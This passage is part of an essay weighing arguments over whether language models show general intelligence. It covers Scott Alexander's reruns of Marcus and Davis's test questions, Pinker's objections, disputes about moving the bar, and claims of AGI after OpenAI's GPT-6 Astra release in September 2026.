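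Alexander did the same with six failures of the original GPT-3 that Marcus and Davis published in August 2020. In one, someone adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, drinks it and dies. In another, a lawyer with stained trousers goes to court in a bathing suit. Alexander gave the newer version four and a half out of six. He gave half a point for the lawyer, who still chose the bathing suit but now knew it was not normal attire for court.

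These reruns probably exaggerate the improvement, because Alexander compared the new model with GPT-2's published failures, not with a new run of GPT-2. GPT-2 samples its words at random, so its answer to the same question can vary between attempts. Suppose it got each of these questions right four times in ten. If a critic published only the failures, GPT-2 would appear to score zero on those questions, but it would still get about four in ten right on a second attempt.

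Marcus accepted that the chance of a correct answer to any given question had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he argued that the newer systems still had the same underlying problem, the lack of a model of the world, so he and Davis could still easily make them fail. He offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4 they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined the bet because he expected the same. They disagreed about whether such failures would eventually disappear, which a list of failures from a single model can't settle.

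Alexander also put the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. One child is a small sample, and the comparison favours the child because language models had failed these questions. Still, anyone who thinks that such mistakes prove the complete absence of a world model would have to say the same of the child, who also made them.

Alexander did make a bet about image generation. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E kept mixing up the parts of complicated scenes, and Alexander expected a somewhat better language model to fix most of this. A reader called Vitor thought that truly solving the problem would take something close to general intelligence, and the two made a three-year bet on the outcome. Alexander declared victory after a few months, which many readers thought was too early. He declared it again in July 2025, once GPT-4o's image generator could draw the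 agreed scenes.

His broader advice, to wait a year or two before calling a failure permanent, has held up well. The bet is weaker evidence for the claim that size alone removes errors, because GPT-4o uses a different method to generate images than DALL-E did in 2022. The bet was also about images, so it applies to text only by analogy.

In 2022, Alexander gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and the trend for text has supported his prediction. The top models now do better than individual people on the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*. Skeptics can still object that models fail in odd places. This is evidence that models work differently from people, but it does not show that they are less able overall.

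Alexander did not claim that correcting errors proves intelligence. Fixing the old chatbot ELIZA so that it no longer restarts the conversation whenever a user says "hello" would not make it intelligent. He wrote that Marcus might be right that language models lack something essential, but that none of the published failures showed what it was.

### Matching people by a different mechanism

The psychologist Steven Pinker took up this dispute in 2022, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. Pinker separated two questions that people tend to confuse: whether the human mind works like GPT-3, and whether making such models bigger is a good way to build better AI. An aeroplane can outdo a bird without flying the way a bird does, so even if bigger models do lead to better AI, the human mind may not work like them.

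On the first, Pinker thought the evidence was clearly negative, and not only because of the blunders. GPT-3 trained on half a trillion words, which he put at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language in three years. Children also need other people to learn language. The hearing children of deaf parents do not learn to speak from radio and television, whereas GPT-3 learned from text with no social setting. A half-trained GPT-3 also does not produce anything like baby talk.

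This case is strong, but it matters little to proto-AGI because hardly any definition of AGI requires a machine to learn language as a child does. It matters most under ARC Prize's definition, which includes efficiency at acquiring skills. A system that needs 10,000 years of speech to learn English learns inefficiently, at least during training.

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. On this view, the phrase "general intelligence" is meaningless, and future AI will consist only of better and better gadgets. Pinker argues that even if every new GPT avoided the blunders of the last one, that would not show that the series was approaching AGI.

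Pinker's definition leaves more room for generality than he allows. A system that can attain many goals in many environments is more general than one that can attain few, and that comparison isn't mystical. Pinker's examples were an autonomous car and a babysitter, and nobody expects the best self-driving system to be good with children. But a single language model can write a legal brief, debug a program and translate a letter, which is a kind of breadth his examples lack.

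One of Pinker's supporting observations also soon became outdated. He wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or draft articles, except to show off what it could do, because nobody had designed it to take in or express intentions. By September 2026, Thompson (2026), in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, could ask whether having a billion users was a disadvantage for OpenAI. Pinker was partly right about the cause, since models became really useful only after developers trained them to follow instructions. But developers did this with the same kind of network, without the new theory of how to represent intentions that Pinker seems to have thought necessary.

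DeBoer is less willing than Pinker to separate how a machine works from what it can do. People often defend machine intelligence by pointing out that a submarine does not have to swim like a dolphin. He replies that human-like intelligence was a goal of AI research for many years, and that calling it unimportant now looks like an admission of defeat. This is a fair point about the history of the field, but it gives no reason to expect machines to be less capable. Alexander took the opposite view to its limit by imagining alien archaeologists who study an AI that wiped out humanity and conclude that it had merely copied the patterns of Caesar and Alexander the Great. They might be right about how the AI worked, but that would not have made it any less dangerous.

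### Moving the bar

After machines passed a test, its designers announced that passing did not count. Philosophy Bear sees this kind of response as a habit, and repeats an old joke that intelligence is whatever computers can't currently do. Philosophy Bear argues that people have become much too good at denying progress towards AGI.

The essay's main example is the Metaculus definition of weakly general AI, which requires vision. Helen Keller could neither see nor hear, and nobody doubts her general intelligence. Philosophy Bear adds that a solid majority of people would fail the four Metaculus tests. The essay's own standard is that a system must make a reasonable attempt at almost every task a person could do through text alone.

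Keller's case shows that a definition of general intelligence should not require sight or hearing, but it does not show that text alone is enough, because she learned language through touch. Philosophy Bear admits that she could find her way through a maze that Great Palm could attempt only if someone described it in words. Philosophy Bear also concedes that the question ultimately depends on definitions.

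One commenter suggested that the bar had never moved, because nobody had defined it properly. According to another, people may have had a vague idea of a machine with virtually all human cognitive abilities, and assumed that anything able to talk sensibly about everything would understand everything. When ChatGPT talked very well but was poor at gathering information and working out what people wanted, they gave up that assumption but kept the idea. Hofstadter had to make a similar correction. In 1979, he expected that a program able to beat grandmasters at chess might find chess boring and prefer to write poetry, but Deep Blue, the program that eventually did it, could not even play checkers.

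It is ordinary scientific practice to drop a test after learning that it does not measure what it was thought to measure. Refusing every test is different, because then no result could change the skeptic's mind. A skeptic who drops a test for good reasons can usually explain what was wrong with it and propose a better one with a pass mark.

*Implications of GPT-2* includes a productive exchange about how to test the model, though it ended in an accusation. A commenter doubted that GPT-2 could correctly continue "if we sort the list [3,1,2,2] we get [1,". Someone replied that even the small public version produced lists that were somewhat more sorted than not. The first commenter then pointed out that text on the web probably contains "2,3" more often than "3,2", so a model could put small numbers in order without sorting them. The commenter proposed asking for the median of [9,2,1,6,8] instead,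 and predicted that GPT-2 would fail at least one time in five on similar random lists.

The new question was harder, but its author had changed it to close a shortcut, much as Levesque and colleagues had excluded the racecar example, and had predicted a failure rate that anyone could check. The prediction still wasn't quite precise enough, because a fair bet would have had to specify how words were chosen from GPT-2's output. Another commenter pointed out that if GPT-2 assigned an 80% probability to the right answer, 6, sampling words according to their probabilities would produce a wrong answer one time in five, while always taking the most likely word would produce none.

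Later in the thread, a critic accused the skeptic of moving the goalposts after someone cited evidence that GPT-3 could do arithmetic without specific training in it. The skeptic denied having changed position, having always made an exception for cases where the training data contained "the exact same problem but with different labels". The two had read that phrase differently. The skeptic meant replacing X with Y in an equation, while the critic thought it covered adding a different pair of numbers. Neither had changed position, but they had used different standards from the start without noticing.

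Some well-known skeptics named their conditions in advance. Etzioni published his "canaries", or warning signs, in 2020, and Marcus and Brundage agreed on their ten tasks at the end of 2024. Hofstadter set no condition, but he rejected the standard before any system met it, so he cannot have changed it in response. The designers of the Winograd challenge most clearly changed their minds after the result, and they admitted it in print.

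Pinker refuses to commit to a single benchmark because scientists normally devise sharper tests as they learn more. That is reasonable for his question about the human mind. No score could persuade him about AGI, since he thinks the word has no meaning. Test results also have little bearing on the arguments of deBoer and of Bender and Koller. This does not make them wrong, but people who hold such views cannot cite a failed test as support and then dismiss a passed one.

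### The AGI declarations of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He was more careful earlier in the briefing. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which he calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and says it is "not unreasonable to feel" that its era has begun. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". AGI Society quotes a more direct statement from his interview with Thompson, recorded before the launch: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

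OpenAI's charter, as Franzen notes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra fell short of human professionals on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it seems unlikely to meet that standard. The definition of AGI once had financial consequences too, because AGI was a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. If skeptics deserve criticism for raising the bar, so does OpenAI's president for replacing a fairly demanding definition with a feeling.

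Jensen Huang, whose company makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, went further and declared that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026) reported his statement on 8 September in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, and he had cited the popularity of AI agents the first time. Huang's commercial interest does not make him wrong, but he made the claim twice in one year on different grounds, so it should not be read as a report that a system has passed a particular test.

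Marcus (2026) replied to Brockman on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He calls the model impressive and a genuine advance by several accounts, but describes his assessment as very tentative. He does not accept success on ARC Prize's games as proof of AGI. He expects Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complains that OpenAI gave early access to enthusiasts but not skeptics, which in his experience tends to produce excitement that later fades.

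He then returned to the ten tasks and wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. He deserves credit for keeping to a standard he had set almost two years earlier, but "any" was becoming hard to defend. One task is to turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. That same month, OpenAI reported that Astra had done this for a stronger model's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One success does not complete the task, which covers proofs from the literature in general, but Astra's result is the kind of work that Marcus and Brundage had in mind.

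Marcus was also delighted by Astra's notes on the ARC games, which he called "*extraordinarily* vindicating". For nearly a decade he had argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and the notes looked like exactly that. If OpenAI's engineers deliberately built in machinery for symbols, Marcus was right that prediction alone would not be enough. If the model learned to write such notes through training, Alexander deserves at least as much credit, because in 2022 he put a 66% chance on AGI arriving without any deliberate addition of that kind. Marcus himself regrets that outsiders know so little about how Astra works, so the question remains open for now.

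The next day, the education writer Stefan Bauschard called Astra "Proto-AGI" in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026). He sees a major advance in agency, computer use and rapid learning, but no proof yet that Astra has robust human-level ability across all of real life or outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Around 2020, people were asking whether the same label might fit a model that could resolve pronouns and write a few coherent pages. Bauschard, an admirer of the technology, gave it to one that can operate a computer and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, so the bar for "proto-AGI" has risen too.
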